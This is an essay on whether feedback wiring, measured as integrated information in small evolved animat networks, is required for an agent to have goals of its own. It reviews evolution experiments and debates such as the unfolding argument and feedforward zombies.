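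Di Paolo and Iizuka do not accept that it is. The circuit could be in another room and send its instructions by remote control. Its two neurons feed back to each other, as the recurrent animat's hidden elements do, so they clearly do not consider such a loop enough.

*Toward Spinozist Robotics* (Iizuka and Di Paolo, 2007) describes their alternative in full. It is a simulated wheeled robot that can approach two kinds of light, A and B. Its network has ten neurons, four of which receive signals from light sensors and two of which drive the motors. Each of the other four has two target ranges for its firing rate, from 0.15 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. While the rate is within either range, the neuron's incoming connections keep their strength. When the rate leaves these ranges, the connections change in a way that pushes it back. The researchers assigned one range to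 light A and the other to light B, and reversed the assignment for half of these neurons.

The networks then evolved in a population of 60. An agent's fitness was

(F_D + F_P) × F_H,

where F_D measures how much closer it got to the correct light, F_P the share of time it spent near that light, and F_H how well its neurons stayed in the matching range. Some trials had one light. Others had two, one of which blinked, and the agent had to approach the steady one. During evolution no agent ever had to choose between two steady lights.

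Iizuka and Di Paolo gave one successful agent this choice 100 times in a row. It always went to one of the lights and usually chose the same kind of light for many presentations, switching only four times. When they stopped its connections from changing after the 20th or the 50th presentation, it never switched again in the period they tested.

They also swapped the two lights while the agent was on its way to A. If they did this early in the approach, the agent turned and went to A's new position. If they did it after about 350 steps, when the agent was already close, it stayed with B. When they instead removed A early on and left only B, the agent usually ignored B, although its ancestors had been selected for approaching any single light. B was within range, since the agent found A when they put it in the same place.

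The agent's surroundings still affected its preference. On average, the preference changed 1.16 times per 100 presentations when the lights were in random positions, and 0.25 times when each new pair appeared in the same position relative to the agent. To measure how committed the agent was, Iizuka and Di Paolo repeatedly restarted it from the same internal state with the lights at different angles. From its state at the 20th presentation, it went to B almost regardless of the angles, and from its state at the 50th, it nearly always went to A. From its state at the 25th, its choice depended heavily on where the lights were.

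On this basis, Di Paolo and Iizuka reject the question of how much of an action comes from inside the agent, a quantity Juel and colleagues later tried to measure. In their view, internal and external factors both contribute to everything the agent does, but how easily its surroundings can divert it varies. They expect an autonomous agent to move between being committed and being open to influence.

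This is a better sign of a goal than a high share of internal causes, since someone pursuing a goal ignores distractions. But the evidence comes from close study of a single agent, and Iizuka and Di Paolo report that agents which linked both behaviours to the right ranges were hard to evolve. The agent also does not maintain itself. Leaving a comfortable range changes its connections but does not endanger it, and the researchers set those ranges. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that it is not yet autonomous. In an organism, internal needs and actions are linked much more tightly. An animal, for example, has to find food to fuel the body that searches for it.

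### Habits that maintain themselves

If self-maintenance had to be biological, no simulated agent, including this one, could have goals that come from it. Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour. They suggest that each repetition of a habit strengthens the nerves, muscles and surroundings that make the next repetition likely. The habit therefore helps to maintain itself, much as a riverbed guides the water that carves it deeper.

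A single habit of this sort is not an agent, and they compare it to a parasite. An agent's identity arises only when many habits depend on one another. Its most general goal is to keep this web of behaviour going, and its more particular goals serve that one. For example, someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass may look in the fridge, go out to a shop and then try a café. Each search is a means to the drink, and the drink serves larger goals, such as feeling at ease among friends.

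Barandiaran and Rama also set conditions on goal-directed behaviour. The goal must shape the action from the start, and the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or get around obstacles. The agent must move on to something else after succeeding, and after failing it must adjust its method, try a different one or give up in a way that affects what it does next. A washing machine that repeats its cycle endlessly does not meet these conditions.

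The animats compensate for different starting positions but fail the rest of the test. Their networks are fixed, so catching a block does not strengthen the tendency to catch another. Missing a block has no consequences either, since the next trial begins the same way after a miss as after a catch. The agent that chooses between lights does better, because experience changes its connections and so affects which light it pursues later. However, its two behaviours hardly form a web for it to maintain.

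An artificial agent whose many learned behaviours supported one another, and faded without use, would be a more serious candidate for having goals of its own. Di Paolo and Iizuka leave room for such an agent, since they think some forms of artificial autonomy may not require a metabolism. But they leave open whether such autonomy is possible in a system that does not physically build itself.

An experimenter could easily program this requirement by writing a rule that weakens any connection an agent does not use, which would make the agent's habits precarious. Albantakis's objection to selection would then apply again, because the experimenter would have decided what the agent stood to lose. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that no organism chose the laws of chemistry by which it decays, and that what matters is whether the agent's own activity holds off the decay. That reply seems right,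 and it would separate such an agent from both animats, which do nothing to hold off any decay. But it would not explain why the survival of a set of habits should matter to the agent that has them.

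## What measurements on evolved populations show about integration

If selection tends to produce networks with feedback, then integration is probably useful. One pair of animats isn't enough to show whether selection has this tendency, especially when both perform perfectly, so researchers have followed whole populations and measured how integration changes as fitness rises.

### A maze that requires one bit of memory

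In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (2011), Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues evolved animats to cross a maze of parallel walls, each with one door. In every doorway, a sensor is on if the next door is to the right and off if it is straight ahead or to the left. The signal disappears when the animat leaves the doorway, so the animat needs one bit of memory to use it. Each animat has six sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Because the animat's gates are slightly random, even a controller written by hand reached only 93% of the highest possible fitness.

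In one study, 64 populations of 300 animats evolved for 50,000 generations, and the final fitness of each run was compared with six measures of complexity. Φ, the integrated information of the network's main complex, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with fitness. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the runs by Φ gave the same order as ranking them by fitness. The other five measures had correlations between 0.34 and 0.78.

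This is good evidence that fitter animats process information in a more complex way, but weak evidence that they need feedback. Edlund and colleagues used an older version of Φ, which can be above zero for a one-way network. Their main complexes usually consisted of sensors and motors, whereas in the block-catching animats only hidden elements can belong to a complex. Their most successful animat reached 88% of the highest possible fitness with a single working hidden element, which stored the door signal through a self-loop. The main path from its sensors to its motors ran one way. An animat that relied on a loop between its motors and its memory element reached 74%.

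The 64 runs also fell into two groups. No animat got above 70% without using the door signal, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between animats that evolved a memory and those that did not.

Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment with 126 populations over 60,000 generations and found a looser relationship. Within single lines of descent, the correlation between fitness and Φ averaged 0.69 but varied widely. To see why, they plotted Φ against fitness for a network from every 1,000th generation of each line, about 7,500 networks. At each level of fitness, no network fell below a certain Φ, and this minimum rose with fitness. There was no corresponding maximum. Einstein, a nearly optimal network they designed by hand, had a Φ of 1.68 bits, just above the minimum for its fitness, while many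 evolved networks had more Φ than their fitness required.

Extra integration does not lower these animats' fitness, so a lineage can accumulate it. Joshi and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, since additional processing in a living brain uses energy. Fitness can also rise without any change in Φ. As Albantakis told Tommaso, a mutation may connect a sensor directly to a motor, which creates a useful reflex but no integration.

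In these maze results, the minimum integrated information (Φ) rises with fitness, but a mediocre navigator can still have a higher Φ than an excellent one. *Consciousness*, a paper on IIT, therefore overstates the results when it describes "a monotonic relationship" between integrated information and adaptation, meaning that better-adapted animats have more of it.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether selection was responsible. After 45,000 generations of normal selection, the highest Φ across 64 lines was 1.57 bits and the highest fitness was about 91%. When they then chose parents at random, the highest fitness fell to 0.03% within 1,000 generations, with a Φ of 0.12 bits. So selection for fitness sustains integration, at least indirectly. But the minimum also rose with fitness for the three other measures they tried, one of which measures only how much information the sensors' states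 carry about the motors' next states. Good navigation in this maze therefore seems to require complex processing of several kinds, and the result doesn't show that integration has a special role.

### Four tasks that require different amounts of memory

The study that produced the two animats gives more direct evidence, because Albantakis and colleagues used the later version of Φ, which is zero for every one-way network. They ran the falling-block experiment with four sets of rules, which differ mainly in how much an animat has to remember, and followed 50 lines of descent for each set.

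In "catch 1, avoid 3", an animat needs memory only to tell which way a block is drifting. In "catch 1, avoid 2", it also needs memory to tell the block's size, because neither size can turn on both sensors at once. A block of size 1 passing over a motionless animat turns a given sensor on for one step, and a block of size 2 turns it on for two.

The task "catch 1 and 4, avoid 2 and 3" has twice as many block sizes but requires hardly any more memory. If both sensors come on together, the block is size 3 or 4, and one step of memory is enough to tell which. An animat that avoids every block larger than size 1 already gets 75% of trials right.

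The hardest task is "catch 3 and 6, avoid 4 and 5". All four blocks can turn on both sensors. Above a motionless animat, the block of size 3 does so for one step, size 4 for two, size 5 for three and size 6 for four. The animat has to combine readings from at least three steps. It also can't rely on a single size cut-off, because it has to catch the smallest and largest blocks and avoid the two in between.

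| Task | Average final fitness | Perfect lines out of 50 | Best score with Φ = 0 | Correlation of fitness with number of mechanisms | Correlation of fitness with Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 1, avoid 3 | 94.2% | 13 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Catch 1, avoid 2 | 94.0% | 22 | 100% | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Catch 1 and 4, avoid 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0 | 96.1% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Catch 3 and 6, avoid 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0 | 89.8% | 0.71 | 0.50 |

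The correlations are averages over the 50 lines. The number of mechanisms covers the whole network, including parts whose connections run in only one direction, which helps explain why it correlates more strongly with fitness than Φ does.

Integration became more common as tasks demanded more memory. In "catch 1, avoid 3", 6 of the 13 perfect solvers had a complex, compared with 16 of 22 in "catch 1, avoid 2". In the hardest task, all eight lines that scored above 90% had one. Average Φ was lowest in "catch 1, avoid 3", even though animats scored much worse in two of the other three tasks. Φ also varied widely among the best individuals. The recurrent animat averaged 0.10 over its trials, while the fittest animat in the hardest task, which got 125 of its 128 trials right, averaged 1.13.

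Albantakis thus took her pair of animats from the task in which fitness was least correlated with integration (Φ), at only 0.11. This suited her purpose, since she needed two perfect solvers with different wiring, but it also means that the recurrent animat's feedback gave it no advantage over the other.

Albantakis and colleagues then kept the "catch 1, avoid 3" task but disabled either one sensor or one motor. Disabling a sensor makes the task depend more on memory. Average fitness fell to 82.8%, but the networks evolved more mechanisms and a higher Φ than those with two sensors. Four lines still reached 98.4%, and three of these had a complex. With one motor disabled, an animat has to coordinate its moves over several steps. Φ rose again, although average fitness was only 78.8% and no animat scored above 87.5%.

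Unreliable sensors had less effect. When each reading had a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of mechanisms and the average Φ stayed about the same. Only the 20 lines that coped best with the errors had clearly more mechanisms. Their complexes were also larger, but the increase was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### Why feedback saves elements

Albantakis and colleagues attribute these trends to the economy of integrated networks. Elements can act as mechanisms individually or in combination, and integrated networks can make more use of the combinations. Feedback also lets a few elements track a longer sequence of events.

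Feedback can let a network do the same task with fewer elements. Suppose a network with steady input has to do something on every third step. Two elements are enough if A copies B and B switches on only when both were off. Starting from 00, the pair goes through 01 and 10 and then returns to 00, so B is on at every third step. In a one-way network, an element with a self-loop can at most double the length of the cycle that reaches it, so the possible lengths are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but not 3. A one-way network could still imitate the pair for the 36 steps of a trial by going through a long sequence of states without repeating any, but it would need at least six elements.

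The advantage depends on a shortage of elements, which the experimenters created by allowing only four hidden ones. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any task if it had enough elements and time. Their results therefore concern what evolves under tight limits and don't show whether a larger one-way network would do just as well.

Feedback may also make it easier for a lineage to change. Across all generations, Albantakis and colleagues counted 332 patterns of behaviour among integrated networks that solved "catch 1, avoid 3" perfectly, and 44 among perfect solvers with a Φ of zero. Integrated networks also changed more often from one perfect solution to another without losing fitness on the way. A varied population is more likely to include an animat that already suits new conditions.

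Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, tested this by adding new block sizes to a task that animats of both kinds had mastered. When the new rules were consistent with the old ones, integrated animats lost less fitness at first, recovered faster, and were still ahead after 30,000 generations. In this short conference report, they mention no such advantage when the new rules were unrelated to the old ones or reversed them. These integrated animats also had many mechanisms, so their advantage may not have come from feedback.

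### Measures that follow the task and measures that follow the wiring

If integration evolves in response to a task, measuring it might reveal more about the task than about the animat. Albantakis examined this problem in 2021 by applying many measures to her agents, which follow a path using turn symbols. An agent scores for each new location it reaches on the path and loses a quarter of a point for each step off it.

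In the simplest condition, each symbol always means the same thing. In the other two, which have two and four symbols, the meanings change from trial to trial, so the agent should ideally learn and remember them. Albantakis calls this associative memory. She evolved 50 populations in each condition and kept only the agents that completed every path. This left 50 agents in the simplest condition, 31 with two changeable symbols and 16 with four, 97 in all.

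Some measures differed mainly between the conditions, and others differed between agents that had solved the same one:

| Kind of measure | Differs mainly between tasks | Differs between solvers of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | number of connected elements | size of the largest group whose members can all reach one another |
| Informational | information in the agent beyond its recent sensor readings | how strongly the elements' states depend on one another |
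| Causal | none | Φ; total strength of all mechanisms; hidden elements' share in causing actions |
| Dynamical | number of different state changes during the task; time taken to settle when the input is constant | none |

The division is imperfect. For example, the total strength of all mechanisms was also higher in the two conditions with changeable symbols. The hidden elements' share in causing actions varied widely within each condition but was unrelated to the other measures of autonomy, so it does not distinguish the recurrent networks.

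Only two of the measures, Φ and the size of the largest group whose members can all reach one another, separate one-way networks from recurrent ones without exception. By definition, a one-way network has a Φ of zero and no such group with more than one member. Both measures therefore describe wiring reliably, but their agreement with the wiring diagram is no evidence that wiring matters for autonomy or goals. In Becker (2022), an article about this research in *Mind and Machine*, Albantakis objects that some measures "capture features of the environment rather than of the agent itself". That is a fair reason to reject them as measures of the agent, but it does not establish which features of the agent are important.

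The study also weakens the link between memory and integration. Agents in the simplest condition used 1.9 hidden elements on average and those in the other two used 3.4, so changeable symbols did favour larger networks. But one-way and recurrent networks both succeeded in all three conditions. The highest values of Φ appeared with two changeable symbols rather than four, probably because the agents facing four found ways around the difficulty. None of the 16 successful agents in that condition used both of the sensors needed to distinguish all four symbols, and two used neither. They could complete the paths with other strategies that took extra steps. The difficulty agents face can therefore differ from what the experimenters intended.

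### Whether complexity leaks in from the environment

DeDeo had raised a related objection in a 2017 discussion with Albantakis about her essay. He wrote that if Φ rises as the environment becomes more interesting, complexity might simply be "leaking in from the environment", so that the network mirrors what happens outside it. As a test, he proposed having animats play a very simple game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. The rules take almost no information to state, but repeated play can become very complicated. If high Φ evolved there, it could not have come from a complicated world designed by the experimenters.

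Albantakis replied that her colleagues Adami and Hintze had already evolved animats to play such games but had not measured integrated information. She expected the result to depend on memory, because a game that an animat can win by reacting to its current input would mostly produce one-way networks. She added that her group was studying "social" animats that could sense one another.

In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020), Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis evolved groups of up to 72 identical animats in a world of two rooms. An animat earned a point for passing through the gate between the rooms, up to four points per trial, and usually lost 0.075 points for colliding with another. Fischer and colleagues ran 30 evolutions of 10,000 generations for each set of conditions. They then tested the animats' reliability, meaning how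 well they performed when group size changed.

Average Φ was highest in groups of 36 and in groups whose size varied at random, and significantly lower in animats that evolved alone. It also tended to be lower when animats evolved in a group of 36 with no penalty for collisions. These animats had as many moving neighbours and could sense them, but had no need to respond to them. This counts against the simplest version of DeDeo's objection, because a busy environment did not raise Φ unless the activity affected fitness. But the evidence is tentative, because Φ varied greatly between evolutionary runs under the same conditions.

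The block-catchers with one sensor provide another reason to doubt that networks merely reflect their surroundings. Their world was the same as before and they received less information from it, yet their Φ was higher. Fischer and colleagues found the reverse effect when they gave animats three sensors for walls and three for other animats, instead of one of each. These animats had the highest fitness and reliability in the study and the lowest Φ. A gap between what a task requires and what an animat can sense at a given moment seems to favour integration.

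A weaker form of DeDeo's objection still holds, because the experimenters create that gap when they choose the task and the sensors. The two-room study also differs from the test he had in mind, because its animats moved around a world with walls, a gate and many neighbours, which takes much more information to specify than the rules of a simple game.

### From usefulness to goals

All of these networks are tiny, and Φ is very hard to calculate for larger ones. Fischer and colleagues could no longer compute it when they gave some animats eight memory elements instead of four. Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, proved that the number of elements sets an upper limit on Φ, so experiments with four hidden elements cover only a small part of the possible range. The block-catchers and path-followers are also deterministic, so one element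 with a self-loop can store a bit perfectly for as long as necessary. If elements sometimes failed, storing a bit might take several of them, and it is hard to predict which kind of wiring this would favour.

Within these limits, the case that integration is useful is fairly strong. When animats have few elements and poor sensors and must combine information over time, those with feedback tend to do better. When one of these constraints eases, the advantage shrinks or disappears, as it did for the animats with extra sensors.

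This matters to Albantakis's argument because it explains how integration could evolve without anyone selecting for it. If goals require integration, selection for performance alone can produce one of their requirements. But the experiments cannot show that goals require it, because the results would be the same if feedback only reduced the number of elements an animat needs. In the two-room world, the animats with extra sensors would rank first by how well they achieved their apparent goal but last by Φ.

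Examining the most integrated networks does not settle the question either. In the fittest animat from the hardest block-catching task, two of the three hidden elements form a joint mechanism that is active while the animat follows a block to the right. When both are on, the network stays in the same state at the next step, and that state switches the right motor on again. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that this mechanism could be read as "keep going right". They present this as an outside observer's interpretation, since the mechanism itself constrains only the three hidden elements, and they leave open what it might mean for the animat.

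## Whether wiring can matter when behaviour is the same

The two perfect solvers may move differently on the way to the same results, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of wiring. Testing wiring alone requires two networks that give the same output for every possible sequence of inputs. Such pairs are easy to construct, and critics of IIT base their best-known objection on them.

### The unfolding argument

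In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) directed the objection at what they call causal structure theories of consciousness, which hold that a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way. These include IIT and recurrent processing theory, which says that we consciously see something only when signals travel back from higher to lower visual areas of the brain.

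The first premise is that science relies on physical measurements, which in this field are based on people's reports. In a typical experiment, a picture flashes up and participants say whether they saw it.

The second premise is the mathematical fact that for any network with feedback there are one-way networks with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa. Doerig and colleagues call replacing one with the other "unfolding". *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on feedback in vision, describes how to unfold any feedback network that runs for a limited time. The method makes a copy of the network for each time step and arranges the copies in order. A signal that would have returned to an earlier element goes instead to that element's counterpart in the next copy, so no signal travels backwards.

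According to the third premise, no experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs unless it measures their internal workings. The fourth premise excludes such measurements as evidence. Researchers cannot decide in advance that a pattern of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are still trying to find out how the brain produces consciousness.

Together, these premises create a dilemma for anyone who thinks consciousness requires feedback. If they accept that the unfolded network is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment could support their theory, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that it lies outside science.

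They illustrate this with an imaginary implant that replaces the part of the brain that processes sound. The implant has no feedback but sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the original tissue would have sent. The patient would describe the sound of rain just as before, and every hearing test would give the same result.

Doerig and colleagues can also add feedback without changing behaviour. They insert a high-Φ device into a one-way network, then add one-way elements that undo the device's effect on the signal. This shows that integration is not sufficient for any particular behaviour. It does not count against Albantakis's view, because she never claimed that integration was sufficient for goals. Unfolding is the greater threat to her view because it concerns whether integration is necessary.

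### Which premises apply to goals

The second premise applies unchanged to goals, because it is a fact about networks. So does the third, including its exception for experiments that measure internal workings.

The first premise applies only in part. People can report their goals, but an animat cannot, so its movements are the only outward evidence of its goals. Albantakis does not accept them as evidence of an intrinsic goal, writing in her essay that "we cannot infer agency from observing apparent goal-directed behavior". She therefore already accepts much of what the argument is supposed to show.

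The fourth premise is the hardest to transfer because Albantakis bases her claim on an argument about what it would take for a goal to mean something to a system. She may examine the wiring directly if that argument is sound, and no experiment on animats is needed to expose a mistake in it. The premise would apply if she were instead proposing that integration happens to accompany goals and then using integration to detect them. That would be circular, because she would need an independent way of knowing which systems have goals.

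### Replacing 2 elements with 35

A small example shows what unfolding costs. Take two hidden elements, A and B, and one sensor, S. At every step, A becomes B XOR S, which means that it switches on if exactly one of B and S was on. B copies A. Both start off:

A(t+1) = B(t) XOR S(t)

B(t+1) = A(t).

Each element affects the other, so the pair has a Φ above zero, like the copying pair. Since B only hands A's earlier state back to it, one can write A's state in terms of the sensor alone:

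A(t+1) = S(t) XOR S(t−2) XOR S(t−4) XOR …

and so on, back to the first or second reading. A is on if an odd number of these readings were on. In a trial of 36 steps, the list never contains more than 18 readings.

A one-way network can produce the same output with a delay line, a chain of elements in which the first copies the sensor and each later one copies the element before it. In a chain of 34 elements, the last holds the reading from 34 steps earlier. An 18-input XOR gate that reads the sensor and every second element of the chain will match A at every step, for all 2^36 (about 69 billion) possible sequences of sensor readings. The chain and the gate use 35 hidden elements instead of 2.

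The match ends at step 37, when A depends on 19 readings, including the first, which has dropped off the end of the chain. If the first reading was on, the two outputs differ. A longer chain would postpone this, but no network without loops can match the pair forever, because it can retain a reading for only as many steps as there are in its longest path.

That changes if elements can read their own previous state. Replace B with an element U that switches whenever the sensor is on, and let A read U, the sensor and itself:

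U(t+1) = U(t) XOR S(t)

A(t+1) = A(t) XOR U(t) XOR S(t).

U is on exactly when A and B would have differed, so A XOR U gives the state that B would have had. The first five steps of one trial show the match:

| Step | Sensor reading | Recurrent pair: A, B | Pair with self-loops: A, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | off | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | off | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | on | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
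| 5 | on | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

A has the same state in both networks at every step, however long the trial lasts. In the one-way network, U affects A but A never affects U, so a cut from A to U destroys nothing and Φ is zero. This case is harder for Albantakis than the delay line. She cannot object that the one-way network uses extra elements or loses information, because it has only two elements and retains everything the recurrent pair does.

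### Feedforward systems with the same internal transitions

In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) developed a general method for constructing such pairs. A philosophical zombie behaves like a conscious being but experiences nothing. Hanson and Walker wanted a zombie that also had the same number of internal states as its counterpart and the same transitions between them.

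In their simplest example, one element is an AND gate and the other an OR gate, and both read the previous states of both elements. The pair has a Φ above zero. Hanson and Walker divide its four states into two equal groups so that all the states in a group move to the same group. One group contains the states in which the elements agree (00 and 11), and the other contains those in which they differ (01 and 10). The system never leaves the group it starts in, so a new first element can record the group by copying its own previous state. A new second element distinguishes the two states within each group, and is an OR gate that reads both new elements.

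| AND/OR pair | Next state | Corresponding state of COPY/OR pair | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |

Without labels, the two systems' state-transition diagrams would be identical. But in the second system, the second element sends no signal back to the first, so Φ is zero. Hanson and Walker conclude that Φ depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, and that a measure of consciousness should give the same value to all systems with the same transitions.

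Their method does not work for every system. For a system of *n* elements, it requires halving the groups *n* times, with the states in each group always moving together, and Hanson and Walker know of no way to tell in advance whether this is possible. They say that for some computations, a network of the same size needs feedback. Their examples also have no changing external input, although the pair with self-loops shows that the same thing can happen in a network with a sensor.

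For the remaining systems, they rely on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks any finite-state machine into a one-way cascade of simpler machines. They take this to mean that every system with a Φ above zero has a one-way equivalent. That goes too far if elements can only be on or off. One of the simpler machines may be a counter that cycles through three states, and on/off elements can keep that cycle going indefinitely only if there is feedback between them, as in the pair that acts on every third step.

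Supporters of IIT accept these examples but draw the opposite conclusion. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) presents three three-element systems that have the same inputs, outputs and transitions between global states, but different complexes and cause-effect structures. On this view the labels are not arbitrary, because each digit stands for the state of a physical element. Switching on the first element of the AND/OR pair is therefore a different intervention from switching on the first element of the COPY/OR pair.

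The examples create a difficulty for a claim Albantakis made in 2017. DeDeo had asked whether the gas in a seminar room performs a computation, since one can map the steps of almost any computation onto the states the gas happens to pass through. Albantakis referred him to a 1996 paper by philosopher David Chalmers on whether a rock implements every finite-state machine. She took its lesson to be that two systems perform the same computation only if all their possible transitions match, including those that never occur, so matching one sequence of states is not enough.

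This answer deals with the gas, but she added that matching all the transitions "basically means the same causal structure". The table above is a counterexample, since every possible transition matches but the causal structures differ. To distinguish the two pairs, she has to require a match element by element. She later wrote explicitly, in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025), that systems can share their whole internal dynamics and still differ in how their components interact.

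### Whether a self-loop is feedback

An element that reads its own last state receives feedback in the everyday sense, because its output returns as an input. This feedback lets two elements do indefinitely what 35 elements without loops can do for only 36 steps. Hanson and Walker nevertheless call their COPY/OR system strictly feed-forward, following the same convention as IIT.

Both hidden elements of the feedforward animat have self-loops, so it counts as feedforward only by the convention that self-loops are not feedback. Without that convention, both animats would be recurrent and would differ only in whether the feedback runs between elements or stays within them. It is less obvious why that difference should decide which of them could have a goal.

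The convention is clear in a simulation, where the programmer has specified the elements, but less clear in hardware. A common type of memory cell consists of two gates that each keep the other in its present state. Whether the cell seems to have feedback between its parts depends on whether an engineer counts it as one element with a self-loop or as two elements that constrain each other.

### What interventions can reveal

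One reply to the unfolding argument is that matching outputs do not make causal structure unobservable. Usher, a psychologist, defended its relevance in a 2021 talk, *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*. Networks that respond identically to their sensors can respond differently to damage, as the XOR example shows. Suppose that an experimenter flips element A once, from on to off or the reverse, in the middle of a trial:

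| Network | Hidden elements | Φ | Effect on A's later output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent pair | 2 | above zero | changed at every second step |
| Delay line and XOR gate | 35 | zero | no change |
| Pair with self-loops | 2 | zero | changed at every step |

In the recurrent pair, the error goes to B and returns to A two steps later. In the delay line, nothing reads A except whatever uses its output, so the error disappears at once. In the pair with self-loops, A passes the error on to itself.

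Doerig and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They treat electrodes and magnetic stimulation of the brain as extra inputs, so a one-way network could reproduce the responses to those too. This can work for any list of interventions fixed in advance. But the experimenter would be using an extra input built to imitate a flip, and flipping the twin's own element A would still have a different effect.

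A one-way network with fixed connections may match a learning network at first but fail to match it once learning has changed the learning network's connections. Over a limited time, however, one can still build a matching one-way network by treating the changing connection strengths as part of the learning network's state and unfolding them with the rest.

The most precise answer comes from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, who calculated how much evidence different experiments provide about a network's inner workings. Let *D*\* be the information per trial that distinguishes a network from the most similar network for which a given claim would be false. An experimenter who accepts a probability of error α needs on average at least

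log(1/α) ÷ D\*

trials to establish the claim. If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

He and colleagues compared a recurrent network of four slightly unreliable parity units with a one-way chain that has the same input-output behaviour at a fixed delay. Integrated information is 0.28 bits in the first and zero in the second. Trials that record only the input and the output at that delay provide no evidence about which network is which. If one inner unit is also recorded, the odds in favour of the right network reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and if all four units are recorded, they do so after about four. He and colleagues also prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a one-way counterpart with the same input-output behaviour at that delay.

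In a network with two units that the experimenter could not observe, recordings of any length left about a third of the possible range of integrated information undetermined. Setting one of the hidden units removed the ambiguity. He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether they had received an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were always right. By swapping activity between runs, they found that two units were enough to carry the answer in ten networks, while nineteen needed three and one needed four.

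This is a good answer to the objection that claims about wiring are unscientific because behaviour cannot test them. But it does not address the fourth premise. An experiment can establish whether a network is integrated, and so whether it meets Albantakis's condition, without showing that the condition has anything to do with goals. He and colleagues make a similar point about consciousness, describing their question about integrated information as one of measurement rather than metaphysics.

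### Lookup tables and the Chinese Room

Albantakis has compared her two animats with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. The answers are sensible, but Searle holds that the person understands none of them. Albantakis told a reader that her essay makes a similar point and offers at least a partial solution. She said the feedforward animat contains no system that could understand anything, so it corresponds to a lookup table, a list that pairs every input with an answer. The recurrent animat at least has a small core that constrains itself.

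The feedforward animat does not fit well with the comparison to Searle's Chinese room. Searle's rule book could include instructions to write notes and consult them later, which would be feedback, and Searle would still deny that the person in the room understood Chinese. The feedforward animat is also very different from a lookup table. Its two sensors can produce 4^36, or about 5 × 10^21, different histories over a trial, and a complete table would need an entry for each. The animat uses only two hidden elements, which store and combine their inputs.

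A smaller table would pass the test. The test has only 64 different trials of 36 steps each, so a table of 2,304 entries could reproduce every move of a perfect animat. But the table would have no entry for a block that changed direction halfway down.

Many people would deny that either table has goals. This gives them a reason to consider more than a system's outputs, but not necessarily to require feedback. They could require the system to keep track of what has happened and use that information to produce its next move, which the feedforward animat does. Albantakis makes better use of lookup tables in her 2025 chapter. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely in the brain, and she asks its supporters which behaviours would show that a giant table contained such a workspace. Anyone who ties goals to an inner function faces a similar question.

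### Functionalism and the limits of the argument

Doerig and colleagues say that their argument favours functionalism, the view that what a system does settles what it is. They conclude that we should describe consciousness "in terms of what it does, and not how it does it". Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reply that the argument relies on behaviourism instead. A behaviourist considers only how a system responds to inputs, whereas a functionalist also considers how its internal states affect one another, and so need not dismiss feedback as a detail of construction. The recurrent pair has four internal states, and the 35 elements that replace it have about 34 billion. A functionalist has to decide which of those differences count, and cannot do so just by showing that the outputs match.

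Usher and colleagues add that the same reasoning would exclude many functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) develops this objection by replacing a program with the shortest program that computes the same function. If this changes a theory's verdict, the theory conflicts with the unchanged behaviour. If no such replacement could change its verdict, the theory is trivial because it only restates what observers already infer from behaviour.

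This dilemma is a bigger problem for some views of goals than for others. Someone who identifies goals with patterns in behaviour can accept that replacing the network never changes an agent's goals, because their view implies it. The selected-effects account, however, bases goals on a history of selection. If an engineer built a one-way twin of an evolved animat, the twin would behave identically but, like the chance duplicate, have no ancestors. Anyone who concludes from its behaviour that it must have the same goals rejects the selected-effects account as well as Albantakis's.

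Albantakis replies to the unfolding argument by pointing to first-person experience. She argues that healthy adults can check their reports against what they experience, which an unconscious twin could not do. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that IIT undermines this check. If a network could give the same reports whatever it experienced, experience would have no influence on reports, and we could not trust the reports IIT itself relies on.

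An intrinsic goal can help to produce an agent's moves even if a twin without one would make the same moves. Similarly, a petrol engine drives the cars that have one, even though an electric motor can drive a car just as well. In the recurrent pair, B's influence on A helps to produce the output. The twin shows that the output does not require this influence, so someone who sees only the output has no reason to infer it.

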